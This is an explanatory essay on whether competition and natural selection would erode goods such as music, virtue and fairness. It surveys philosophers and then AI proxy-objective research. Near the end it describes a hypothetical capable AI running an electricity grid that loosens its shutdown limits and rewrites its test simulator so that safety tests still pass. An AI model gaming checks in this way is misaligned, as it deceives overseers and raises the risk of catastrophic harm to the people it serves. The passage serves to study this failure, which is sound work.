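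Ross usually insisted that only states of mind, or relations between them, are good in themselves, so an empty concert hall would have no value in itself. The survivors' loss is a loss of states of mind, such as kindness and understanding, which they can lack without feeling the lack, as many people do now.

Ross went further and held that any amount of virtue is worth more than any amount of pleasure. If so, no number of happy drain-diggers could make up for the loss of virtue. One of his arguments was that people often feel a duty to become better but rarely, if ever, feel a duty to get pleasure for themselves. Skelton (2024), in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, replies that this doesn't follow, because people could think it wrong to pursue their own pleasure at the expense of duty without thinking virtue infinitely more valuable.

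The ranking also has consequences that are hard to accept. Ross would have to prefer a world of terrible pain to a world of great happiness that contained one more minor sin. A pluralist who drops the ranking still counts the disappearance of virtue as a loss, but has to weigh it against whatever the country gained. If its people had escaped famine and disease by becoming a little less generous, the exchange might have been worth making.

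### Parfit on losing the best things in life

Gains in population raise the same problem of weighing. In the valley example used to test Spencer's view, the small, happy population had more total pleasure than the crowded one, but a little over 10,000 more people would have given the crowded one the larger total. Derek Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, examined where this reasoning leads.

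If a greater total of happiness is always better, then for any population of ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He imagined that the people in the larger population never suffer but have only "muzak and potatoes" (muzak is bland background music). The same conclusion follows if the total includes everything that makes life worth living, not only happiness.

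Parfit used three outcomes to show that rejecting the rule about totals does not remove the problem. The numbers here are illustrative and measure how well each person's life goes.

| Outcome | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | Nobody |
| A+ | 1 million people at 100 | 1 million people at 60 |
| B | 1 million people at 90 | 1 million people at 90 |

The second group in A+ lives across an ocean that nobody has crossed. Their lives are well worth living and their existence harms no one, so it is hard to believe that A+ is worse than A. B seems better than A+, because each person in the worse-off group gains 30, each person in the better-off group loses only 10, and everyone ends up equal. If B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B cannot be worse than A. Yet most people think B is worse than A, because it has twice as many people but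 they are all worse off. Parfit also constructed a longer series in which each step looks like an improvement and the last outcome is an enormous population with muzak and potatoes.

Parfit suggested that one of the early steps is not an improvement after all. In his example, Mozart's music disappears in the first step, Haydn's in the next, then Venice, then Verona. He proposed that losing one of the best things in life is a change for the worse, even if it brings a great net benefit to the people affected. He called this view perfectionism, and counted the best creative activities, aesthetic experiences and relationships among the best things in life.

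The people in Parfit's drab world have barely worthwhile lives and have also lost most of the best things. Parfit noticed that this world seems less repugnant if everyone in it has one of the best experiences once in a lifetime. The contented country separates the two problems, because its people are happy but have none of the best things. If it still seems worse than a musical country, low happiness cannot fully explain why the drab world seems repugnant.

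How bad it would be for eudaemonic agents to survive as a shrinking share of the population also depends on which form of perfectionism we accept. Parfit worried about the best things disappearing from the world. A single valley of musicians might prevent that, even if billions of people elsewhere never heard music. For Ross, each person without virtue or knowledge would be a missed opportunity for more good.

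Parfit raised serious objections to his own suggestion. Mozart and muzak seem to belong to different categories, but Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak. It is hard to see why the best music should be worth more than any amount of music that is almost as good. The claim also becomes absurd near the bottom of the scale, since nobody would refuse great benefits to the worst off just to save a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*. And a perfectionist has to explain why preserving masterpieces should not take priority over preventing great suffering. Parfit admitted that the view sometimes seemed crazy to him, but he saw no other way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

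Others accept the conclusion. *The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't* attributes the repugnance to a failure of imagination, since "muzak and potatoes" may suggest something like a medieval peasant's life. But Parfit specified that the people in his drab world never suffer. Readers may similarly picture the drain-diggers as exhausted, although they enjoy their work in the example.

### Whether origins discredit these judgements

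Evolution shaped the mind of everyone who judges the contented country. Darwin thought people raised like hive-bees would feel a duty to kill their brothers. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin doubted this, because many human societies had controlled theirs by killing baby girls. If he was right, intelligence alone would not lead the bees to human morality. They might even think that a human family whose brothers were all alive lacked something precious.

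In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street developed this thought into an argument against realism about value. Realists believe that at least some truths about what is good, or what people should do, do not depend on anyone's attitudes. A realist can therefore say that the contented country has lost something even if everybody, after careful reflection, would deny it.

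Street begins by claiming that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think they have reason to survive, to help their children more than strangers and to return favours. These are the judgements one would expect if selection had shaped them, and chimpanzees seem to have similar tendencies. Street thinks people inherit simpler inclinations rather than complete moral judgements, and that these inclinations influence the judgements they make later. If humans had evolved more like lions, men would often feel that killing another man's children was called for, and the mothers would not hold it against them.

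Realists then have to decide whether this influence is related to the independent truths they believe in. If it is not, letting selection shape one's values would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. It might arrive, but only by luck, so most value judgements would probably be wrong. Careful reflection would not help, because people can test a value judgement only against others, which have the same origin.

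Alternatively, a realist can claim that selection favoured people who recognised what was truly good, just as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street thinks it is simpler and clearer to explain our judgements about what is good by the behaviour they caused. The judgement that one should return a favour led people to act in ways that left more descendants, much as the reflex to pull a hand back from a hot surface protects the body. The judgement would have had this effect whether or not it was true.

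Dale and Saad compare the problem to learning that a pill made you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might be true (one species does grow wild there), but you would no longer have any reason to hold it. If Street is right, a realist may likewise have no reason to prefer Ross's virtuous world.

Selection also produced the survivors' indifference to music and their desire for grandchildren, so a realist could not take their contentment as a sign that nothing was missing. Some philosophers use evolutionary arguments only against particular values. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolutionary explanations undermine egoism but not concern for everyone's good. On that view, sympathy for a childless stranger might be easier to defend than a preference for one's own family.

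Skarsaune argues that realists have a reply whether or not pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it. If it is, selection pushed people's values towards the truth by leading them to value what they enjoy, even if it never favoured the ability to recognise what is good. If it isn't, most human value judgements are mistaken anyway, and Darwin's theory makes the realist's position no worse. Skarsaune adds that people can resist other inherited inclinations more easily. Christian ethics, for example, rejects the impulse to repay harm with harm.

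This reply defends realism better than it defends the value of music. If selection makes the survivors enjoy digging drains, digging drains becomes good for them in the same way as music. Skarsaune does not hold that only pleasure and pain matter, but his argument does not support Ross's claim that the survivors lack something besides pleasure.

Other realists defend the explanation that Street rejects, that selection favours people who recognise what is good. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. But this explanation would be hard to use in defence of music. If it is right, the survivors, who have undergone more selection, might be expected to recognise what is good at least as well as their ancestors did. A realist would have to explain why selection once led people towards the truth about music and then away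 from it.

Street concludes that truths about value depend on people's attitudes. Dale and Saad illustrate this with etiquette, where different attitudes would have made different manners correct. On this view, the survivors could be right by their own standards that nothing is missing. But people today are right by theirs that a great deal would be, so the loss can still matter to those who can prevent it.

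### Yudkowsky's answer

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky sees no reason for people to give up their values when they learn where those values came from. *Thou Art Godshatter* explains why selection gave people many separate desires instead of the single goal of reproducing. Early brains could not work out that eating fat in autumn would help an animal survive the winter and breed in spring, so selection could only make the fat taste good. When human ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already liked. People now listen to Bach on a CD whether or not it helps them reproduce.

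Yudkowsky thinks creatures that cared only about inclusive fitness are possible in principle. They would eat because they had worked out that starving prevents reproduction, and investigate things because they knew useful discoveries sometimes come unexpectedly. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren until illness made them more of a burden than a help, and would then kill themselves. Most people find this horrifying. Yudkowsky accepts that evolution produced the tastes by which people judge such a life, but he doesn't think that is a reason to discount them.

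He argues that explaining how a desire arose gives us no reason to drop it. A mother who learns that hormones helped her bond with her baby doesn't conclude that the baby matters less. Frances Power Cobbe, a critic of Darwin, feared that virtue would end if people generally accepted his theory of morals. Darwin hoped that few people's belief in virtue rested on so weak a foundation. Many people have since accepted that moral feelings evolved, and they still keep promises and love their children.

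This answer does not refute Street, who argues only against values that are independent of people's attitudes. Nor would it persuade the survivors, who could also ask why it should bother them that selection had removed their ancestors' love of music. Yudkowsky's argument works for people who already care about music and are deciding what kind of future to aim for.

### How much change is acceptable

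Robin Hanson is less attached to present values. He describes a change he could accept, in which our descendants communicate so much by text that they stop talking aloud and mostly lose interest in music. They still enjoy other forms of art, and a few people who pay attention to sound keep music going. Hanson doesn't think this future would be terrible, and he certainly doesn't think it would be bad enough to justify desperate risks to prevent it.

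Hanson also asks how general the values worth preserving are. Hardly anyone insists that people in a thousand years must like today's songs or clothes. At the other extreme, a wish to reproduce could survive almost any other change. People who fear value drift presumably want to preserve something in between, such as a love of beauty, and Hanson sees no obvious reason why everyone should choose the same level of generality.

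His example makes drift look milder than it might be, because its readers replace symphonies with poems, while the drain-diggers have neither, and nothing in their place. The readers would still have aesthetic experiences, so Ross could count much the same kind of good in their lives. Parfit might regret the end of Mozart but welcome poems that were just as great.

Hanson predicts a larger change than a move from music to poetry. He expects that if competition continues, our descendants will come to value reproduction directly and abstractly, fairly soon on an evolutionary timescale, and he thinks their values would never need to change again after that. This is close to the desire reading of the thought experiment, in which people pursue music, love and fairness only as far as these lead to more descendants. Someone could accept the move from music to poetry and still reject this larger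 change.

### Love and virtue kept for their usefulness

Such descendants might still keep much of what looks like love. A foster mother who sits up with a sick boy because she can't bear to see him suffer loves him, even if the official who recruited her cares only about the birth rate. But if she nursed him only because she wanted grandchildren, she wouldn't love him, even if she cared for him just as well.

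Ross's theory supports this distinction because, as Skelton notes, he held that an action's intrinsic value comes only from its motive. The foster mother who wants to spare the boy pain has a virtuous motive, and the one who wants grandchildren does not, even if they do the same things. A hedonist would see no difference between them as long as the boy and everyone else felt the same in both cases. A preference theorist might see one, since most children want their parents to love them, and a boy who wrongly believed he was loved would not have what he wanted.

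Honesty raises a similar question. In one of Ross's examples, a dying man gives his property to someone who promises to pass it on to an heir. The heir doesn't know about the promise, and a third person could make better use of the property. Ross thought giving it to the third person would be outrageous. Suppose that in the imagined country the heir is childless and the third person has six hungry children. People who value honesty only as a way to have more descendants would break the promise and feed the children, since nobody could ever find out. People with an unthinking habit of honesty might keep the promise, even if their ancestors acquired the habit because it usually helped them have more descendants.

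Ross ranked the desire to do one's duty above every other motive, and he allowed that an action can be morally good even when it is not right. A woman raised like one of Darwin's bees might love her brother and kill him only because she sincerely believed it was her duty. Ross could condemn the killing, but he would have to count her motive as virtuous. His account therefore implies, though he might not have welcomed it, that a society devoted to reproduction could do terrible things and still contain a great deal of virtue in his sense, if its people had children out of duty instead of desire.

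## Can a society keep these goods under competition?

A society's people may want to keep music, friendship and fair courts even if these leave it with fewer descendants. In the earlier calculation, a 10% reproductive disadvantage cut the eudaemonic agents from 99% to 50% of the population in 44 generations. Bostrom does not think evolutionary theory makes this decline inevitable, because people can intervene. He sees only two ways to do so: preventing fitness-maximisers from arising, or changing society so that fitness-maximisers no longer leave more offspring than everyone else.

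### Preventing fitness-maximisers from arising

Random mutation is the easier problem to prevent. Uploads could check each copy against the original before running it, and parents could screen embryos. But a person can become a fitness-maximiser without any mutation. A girl in the imagined country might grow up loving music, then meet a preacher who persuades her that every hour away from the nursery is wasted. Uploads that combine modules from different minds might develop motives nobody predicted. Bostrom thinks a society might be able to rule out such changes only by banning experiment, enhancement and social reform, and he considers such a static society undesirable in itself.

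Prevention may also come too late. Some people alive today would copy themselves many times and give up all their leisure if they could. Even a few of them would eventually dominate, and Bostrom sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical. He thinks prevention can play only a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

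### Taxes and subsidies

Every society's laws, wages and customs already influence which kinds of people have the most children. Because who counts as fit depends partly on these arrangements, Bostrom objects to describing intervention as help for the weak and unfit. Banning the fitness-maximisers' way of working would be simple but wasteful, because it is the most efficient way to do many tasks. He prefers to tax that way of working and subsidise the eudaemonic way of life. People would then still use the efficient methods where they bring the greatest gains.

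Suppose again that fitness-maximising couples raise 2.4 surviving children on average and eudaemonic couples 2.16. If there are equal numbers of each, the country can take enough food from every fitness-maximising couple to raise 0.12 of a child and give it to a eudaemonic couple. Both types then average 2.28 children, so neither grows faster than the other. If only 1% of couples are fitness-maximisers, each must give up nearly 0.24 of a child, but the total is small and the other 99% can outvote them. If 99% are fitness-maximisers, each would need to give up very little, but eudaemonic couples would need their consent. So the policy is easiest to introduce while fitness-maximisers are rare.

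A country could protect eudaemonic agents without discouraging all non-eudaemonic ones. People benefit from many other species that don't threaten them, and Bostrom thinks eudaemonic agents could likewise benefit from useful neighbours who don't care about music. Unconscious robots that owned property might hold a growing share of the world's wealth and still make the eudaemonic agents richer. He aims to protect the eudaemonic agents' total resources, whatever their share.

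### Why markets might not be enough

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would protect the eudaemonic agents. Without such reasons, an economist might ask why music needs a subsidy, since people who value it can pay for it themselves and governments do not usually tax investment to increase people's enjoyment.

Property rights may fail, because powerful fitness-maximisers could seize what the musicians own or persuade governments to pass laws that favour fitness-maximisers. Musicians could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain because they are less productive. Even perfectly enforced property rights would protect only what people already own, and fitness-maximisers could still be the first to claim whatever is unowned.

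Values may also change. If some musicians' children become fitness-maximisers, the eudaemonic agents can keep up their numbers only if at least as many fitness-maximisers become eudaemonic.

Finally, the survival of music may be a public good, meaning that everyone who wants it benefits whether or not they have paid. Suppose a million people would each pay £10 to ensure that music still exists in a thousand years, and a fund of £2 million, or £2 each, could guarantee it. But one person's £2 makes almost no difference to whether the fund succeeds, so each spends the money on something else and the music dies out.

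Bostrom suggests that eudaemonic agents would not necessarily lose an open fight for resources. Unlike plants competing for sunlight, they could form alliances, perhaps with some fitness-maximisers. If technology let agents bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents, such as musicians, might join the winning side on good terms and be safe from then on. But he thinks war is a wasteful and risky way to reach this result, and that the world could reach it directly by forming one stable alliance.

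### The singleton

A country can subsidise music so that its musicians aren't outcompeted by their neighbours, but it still has to compete with other countries. If it spends a tenth of its harvest on concerts while a rival spends the same amount on settlers and soldiers, the rival grows faster. Selection then acts on countries instead of families. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could keep up the policy indefinitely, because it would have no outside competitors.

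A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a lasting alliance of leading powers. It could even be a moral code so widely shared that people enforced it themselves. Bostrom thinks it could leave most of daily life alone and allow experiments, as long as it could step in when an experiment threatened its constitution. If it settled other planets, all the settlers would have to want to obey its basic laws and pass that desire on to their descendants.

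He concedes that creating a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, global, oppressive regime. He therefore leaves open whether anyone should try to create one now, even if nothing else could prevent his scenarios. An authority strong enough to tax fitness-maximisers everywhere could also order everyone to have as many children as possible, like the planner in the imagined country, and no one could escape by moving to another country.

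In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why such a regime might last. With no outside world for comparison, its rulers would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. The government could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it last, because officials can follow a rule against all change more easily than one against only the changes that threaten the regime.

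Robin Hanson has nearly the opposite fear, that a world government would decay. Bodies age, and firms, legal systems and software also seem to get worse as they grow old and complicated. Usually a younger competitor replaces them. Hanson thinks competition at the largest scale has so far been the only robust remedy, and a world government would remove it. He would rather people tried new institutions on a small scale, so that others could copy the ones that worked. His evidence is indirect, because most firms and empires that decayed had competitors. It shows that large organisations decay, but not how quickly a world government would. Even slow decay would matter for a policy that has to last for ever. As Assadi points out, even a million years of world government would be a tiny fraction of the time that life on Earth has left.

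### Agreements between rivals

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A world government might prevent this, but he thinks strong agreements between independent powers might too. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing without an outside authority. They limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places, spaced so that boats did not interfere with each other. Each fisher drew a place by lot and moved along by one every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers watched one another and enforced the rules themselves.

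Fishers can see who has taken the wrong place, but a country that agreed to limit its growth would find it harder to check on its neighbours. It would also have to worry that a neighbour that grew stronger would immediately demand more. Assadi suggests that countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke an agreement, or build machines together to enforce it. But machines can be designed to cheat. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that seemed to inspect nuclear warheads honestly but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material passed as a warhead. Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will help honest bargainers more than deceivers.

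In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, Joe Carlsmith asked which forms of competition an agreement could stop if everyone kept it. Suppose two villages each give up their evening concerts to make spears because the other is doing so. Both would prefer more music and fewer spears, so a reliable agreement would benefit both. Arms races between countries often work like this. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help people avoid many contests that leave everyone worse off, and he thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch does not distinguish these contests clearly enough from a harder problem.

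The problem is harder when one side has nothing to gain from stopping. Carlsmith imagines agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and calls them locusts. A village of locusts would turn down the offer of fewer spears and more music, because it has no use for music and wants to expand for the sake of expanding. In his larger example, civilisations race to settle the universe. Settlers who wanted to use the stars for something would gladly agree not to burn them for a little extra speed, but locusts would burn them anyway.

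If no agreement is possible, the remaining option is to stop locusts from arising or becoming powerful. Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. A government that looked for future rivals among its own people could easily become a tyranny or end all growth and discovery. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of such control.

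### Copying the rival's strategy

Locusts are a threat only if wanting nothing but growth gives them an advantage. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the idea that it doesn't. He was asking whether people could compete with AI systems that had bad goals. The assumption is that a group of people with similar resources could do whatever such a system could do to gain influence, and then use that influence for their own ends. The name comes from mathematics. In noughts and crosses, for example, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could steal it.

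People can compete well without caring about winning for its own sake. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a security guard to protect their children because they love them. The children do not need to be good at fighting. Similarly, a country of musicians might hire the most efficient farmers and soldiers, match its rival's growth and spend the proceeds on concerts.

But paying for concerts every year is a problem if the competition never ends, because a rival that reinvests everything will pull ahead. To copy the rival's strategy, a country would have to postpone the concerts. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, argues that a civilisation racing to settle space could likewise postpone what it values. Its probes would travel as fast as its rivals' until they reached the most distant galaxies they could, and only then start creating happy lives. The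 instructions to do this might take up a billionth of a probe's memory and slow it by a trillionth. After ten billion light years, the probe would be a hundredth of a light year behind, far less than the delay a chance collision might cause.

Shulman's race has an end, because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach. If it went on forever, even a trillionth would eventually matter. His probes can also use error-correcting codes to preserve their instructions. Human families have neither advantage. If musical families gave up music for 44 generations to keep up with their rivals, and the share of their descendants who wanted it back fell by 5% in each generation, only about a tenth would still want it at the end. Parents cannot postpone loving a child until the race is over, because the child will have grown up by then.

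Carlsmith lists other ways in which the assumption might fail:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, steal or break promises when their rivals do not.
- The most effective strategy might itself involve suffering or tyranny, so that copying it would destroy what they wanted to protect.
- They may have weak members to defend, as in the earlier case of a people that will not abandon its disabled children.
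- They may spend time and money making sure that their descendants share their values, while a rival that does not care saves the expense.
- They may stop to think before taking risks.

He acknowledges that choosing locusts as the rival is a little unfair, since he can pick whichever values would do best against good ones. Real competitors might have scruples and weaknesses of their own, so the assumption could be false in general and still hold against the rivals a society actually faces.

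### Whether patience wins

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues, more optimistically, that natural selection does not favour selfishness in the long run. Anyone who cares about the distant future, for whatever reason, has a motive to survive and gather resources. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will compete with a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Selection should therefore favour patience. Suppose two families have equal fortunes that earn 5% a year. One spends enough that its fortune grows by only 1% a year, while the other's grows by 4%. After a century the patient family is about 19 times richer, whether it is saving to fund an orchestra or to enrich its descendants.

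Christiano has to explain why patient altruists do not already run the world. One reason he gives is that animals, including people, rarely work backwards from a distant goal. Evolution could therefore make them expand only by giving them short-term desires that happened to have that effect. Another is that parents pass on their values poorly to their children. Foundations have the same difficulty because new staff bring in the values of the wider population. He expects both obstacles to shrink if people can one day build successors that plan well and share their goals. However, he conceded in reply to a reader that values could change in important ways during the transition to intelligent machines.

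Crawford (2024) objects in *Should we expect the future to be good?* that fanatics can be patient too. He models a population in which 1% are far-sighted people with values like Christiano's, 0.2% are far-sighted fanatics, and the rest think only of the near future. He assumes that the first group spreads at a rate of 1.5 and the fanatics at 1.8, compared with 1 for everyone else. The first group's share initially rises to just over 20%. After about eight steps, however, the fanatics have become so common that the first group's share starts to fall, and it never recovers.

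Crawford chose these rates to show what could happen, and admits that no group is likely to keep the same advantage for ever. People who think carefully and cooperate well may achieve more than fanatics, but fanatics may recruit faster in a crisis and have fewer doubts about seizing power. He concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign a probability to the outcome. His objection matters for the imagined country because patience could protect the goods only from people who want everything now, and a man who wants descendants above all else may be as patient as any music lover.

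### The defenders' advantage

The musicians would not need to match their rivals if they could hold on to what they had. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the continents, but the sea protected even small populations on remote islands until ships could reach them. Some Andamanese still live by hunting and gathering. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can attack another.

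Assadi leaves open whether technology will favour defenders before then. Carlsmith says he often meets people who are confident that it will do so in space, which surprises him. A strong defence would solve only part of Bostrom's problem, because the island's musicians would survive but locusts could still take everything outside the island.

Assadi combines the three safeguards into a rough calculation. If competition is bound to decide the future without a world government, strong agreements or a strong defensive advantage, then the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong agreements if there is no world government, and a 50% chance of no defensive advantage if there is neither. The chance that all three are missing is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 18%. This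 is a minimum, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. Assadi does not offer figures of his own, but he argues that nobody can dismiss the danger without being very confident that at least one of the safeguards will exist.

An evolutionary future need not be bad by this definition. Carlsmith finds some reasons to think a world of locusts would be less bleak than it sounds. Locusts that compete with each other have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would need intelligence and would keep learning. Consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself, in which case competition could not remove it without also removing intelligence. The locusts' world might also be as varied as an ecosystem. Carlsmith is less hopeful about beauty, since missiles work well without being beautiful, and about kindness to those too weak to return it. He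 suggests that people's feelings about wild nature may be a guide to how they would feel about such a world. He still thinks it could be so bad that nobody should just let it happen.

### Large families

Religious groups with very large families are the closest thing to a test among people today. The Hutterites, who once averaged nine children per woman, own property in common, care for members who cannot work, and sing together, although they have traditionally avoided musical instruments. So a group can have many descendants and keep several of these goods.

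In the second half of the twentieth century, Hutterite women began to marry later and stop having children sooner, and their families shrank to roughly half their earlier size. Within two generations, cultural change had removed much of the Hutterites' reproductive advantage, though they still had more children than their neighbours.

A group's growth also depends on how many of its children stay in it. About 85% of Amish children join the church as adults, while other strict groups lose most of theirs. Suppose a group with large families starts as 1% of the population. Everyone else, including people who leave the group, has two children per couple, and every child grows up and marries.

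| Children per couple | Share who leave | Children who stay | What happens to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 8.1 | Becomes a majority after 4 generations |
| 5 | 10% | 4.5 | Becomes a majority after 6 generations |
| 5 | 40% | 3 | Levels off at a third of the population |
| 5 | 60% | 2 | Keeps its numbers, but its share shrinks |

In the third case the group never becomes a majority, because those who leave add so many people to the rest of the population. A research note that Assadi recommended on Hear This Idea argues that high fertility passed from parents to children is not enough by itself to make a population grow in the long run. Groups that keep most of their children often do so through separate schools and limited contact with outsiders, which may be harder to maintain once they are half the country.

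Genes affect family size too. A study of Australian twins that Bostrom cites attributed 39% of the variation in women's reproductive fitness to genetic differences. Studies that measure common genetic variants directly put the figure for number of children nearer 10%. The breeder's equation estimates the change in a trait's average per generation by multiplying its heritability by the selection differential, which for number of children is the variance divided by the mean. If women average 1.6 children with a standard deviation of 1.2, the selection differential is 1.44/1.6, or 0.9 of a child. With a heritability of 0.39, the average would rise by 0.35 in one generation and pass 2.1, roughly the replacement level, in two. With a heritability of 0.1, it would take seven generations, or about 200 years.

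These predictions describe what selection would do if nothing else changed. Birth rates in most countries have fallen over the last two generations, so other causes have been stronger. Religious differences in birth rates have also changed. In the twin study, Catholic women had about 20% higher fitness than women of other religions, but mostly Catholic Italy and Spain now have some of the lowest birth rates in Europe. Genes for larger families also need not work against music, since they may act by leading people to start a family earlier.

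For ordinary human beings, a return to high fertility could take anything from a few generations to many centuries, and the loss of these goods could take longer still or never happen. A country would have time to notice that musicians were becoming rare and to change its taxes in response. With uploaded minds, there might not be time to respond. A copy wants everything its original wants, so none of the offspring would leave the group as Amish children sometimes do, and a new generation might take a week. Laws or agreements to limit copying would probably have to be in force before the first uploads ran.

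## What the case shows about pursuing a single objective

Musicians need a subsidy in the imagined country because music has no value there except through its effect on the number of descendants. The same difficulty arises whenever someone maximises one measure and ignores everything else, which engineers call single-objective optimisation. Such an optimiser keeps what its objective needs and sacrifices the rest. Alexander and Millidge could both accept this, since they disagree mainly about which goods reproduction needs and how much of each.

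### Dividing a hundred units

Suppose the country has 100 units of labour to divide between food, childcare, music and courts, and its welfare is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts. Each extra unit in an area then adds less than the one before. An even split gives a welfare of 4 × √25, or 20. A planner who cared only about food would put all 100 units into it, which would quadruple the food supply but halve the country's welfare to √100, or 10.

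Now suppose the planner maximises the number of offspring, which equals √(food × care). Ninety units of food and ten of care give only 30 offspring, because well-fed infants still die without enough care. Fifty units of each give 50, the highest number possible. Childcare gets twice as much labour as under the even split, although the planner doesn't value it for its own sake. Music and courts get nothing. Welfare is 2 × √50, or about 14.1, which is better than 10 but well short of 20.

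Under a different formula, the planner could keep the courts as well. If children needed food, care and law to grow up, the planner would provide all three and drop only the music.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about what happens when a designer gives a powerful machine an incomplete goal. They compare the designer to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. The machine's goal is a proxy, a measure that someone pursues in place of what they really want. The model makes four main assumptions:

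- People care about several features of the world, and more of each is always better.
- Resources are limited, and more of any feature always uses some of them up.
- The proxy covers only some of the features, and rises with each one it covers.
- The machine keeps raising its score as far as the resources allow.

If the machine ever settles into a final state, every feature outside the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could still improve its score by reducing one of those features slightly and using the freed resources for something the proxy measures, so the state would not be final.

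The lowest possible level might still be tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions for disaster. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, as happens when, for example, each further gain in a feature is worth less and less compared with what it takes to achieve. Second, at least one neglected feature must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the machine will eventually push welfare below any given level, however low. Without the first condition, this is not guaranteed, because a machine could pursue some incomplete proxies for ever and still keep returning to an acceptable state.

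The harm from neglecting a good therefore depends greatly on how far that good can fall. At worst, people stop making music, which in the 100-unit example reduces welfare by a limited amount. Neglecting justice can lead to something worse than its absence, because a country can enslave people as well as ignore their complaints.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a company that uses a machine to rank posts for its users. The company cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but its proxy includes only revenue and quality. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, so this is another form of the 100-unit example. The highest possible total is 20, with a score of 5 on each feature. If no score can fall below zero, the machine ends with about 7.1 on each of the two features it counts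 and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1. At first the machine raises the total, because the original ranking neglected revenue. The total then levels off and falls below its starting point, whichever two features the company chooses.

The theorem assumes that more of any feature always uses up resources, and this is the assumption that matters most for the thought experiment. It is false of childcare in the offspring example, where cutting care from 50 units to 40 leaves the country with fewer children, however the planner uses the 10 units saved. The theorem therefore applies only to love and fairness beyond the amount that reproduction needs, and it doesn't refute Darwin or Millidge.

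### When a measure becomes a target

A measure can also mislead because it contains errors. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. When Romania's government tried to increase births, for example, its policy also led to more abandoned children.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how common extreme errors in the measure are.

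Suppose a planner rewards the villages that report the most surviving children. If every clerk miscounts by two or three, the top village probably does have many children. But if one clerk in a thousand invents ten thousand children, the top village's count is almost certainly fraudulent. Statisticians call errors of this second kind heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that heavy-tailed errors can let a system reach arbitrarily high scores with almost no real improvement. If extreme errors are very rare and unrelated to the true goal, optimising the measure can bring unlimited real gains.

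*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the error to depend on the goal. In its mildest case, both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. The goal then keeps rising with the score, even though the correlation between goal and score approaches zero among the highest scorers. If the goal has four times the variance of the error and the two are unrelated, the goal accounts for about four fifths of any extreme score.

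In another constructed case, large errors go with low achievement of the goal, and the expected achievement shrinks towards zero as the required score rises. In one version, doubling a high required score cuts the expected achievement to a quarter. In another, where extreme errors are rarer, doubling it cuts the expected achievement to an eighth, so a measure with fewer extreme errors is not always safer.

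Measuring welfare by number of descendants would be harmful if the families with the most descendants had given up the most to have them, but fairly harmless if people with good friends and fair neighbours also tended to have the most descendants. We cannot determine from the theorems which is true of a human society.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that almost any fixed goal that judges only outcomes leads to catastrophe if the machine pursuing it is capable enough. A machine that acts at random does little damage, because serious damage takes skill. In the paper's example, a very capable program runs an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages occur because equipment shuts itself down when a reading looks dangerous, so the program loosens the limits that trigger a shutdown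 and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. This makes outages rarer but increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

The designer could forbid these two tricks, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many others to list in advance. A safe goal would have to specify acceptable outcomes and a huge number of alternatives in case the preferred ones couldn't be achieved. They suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

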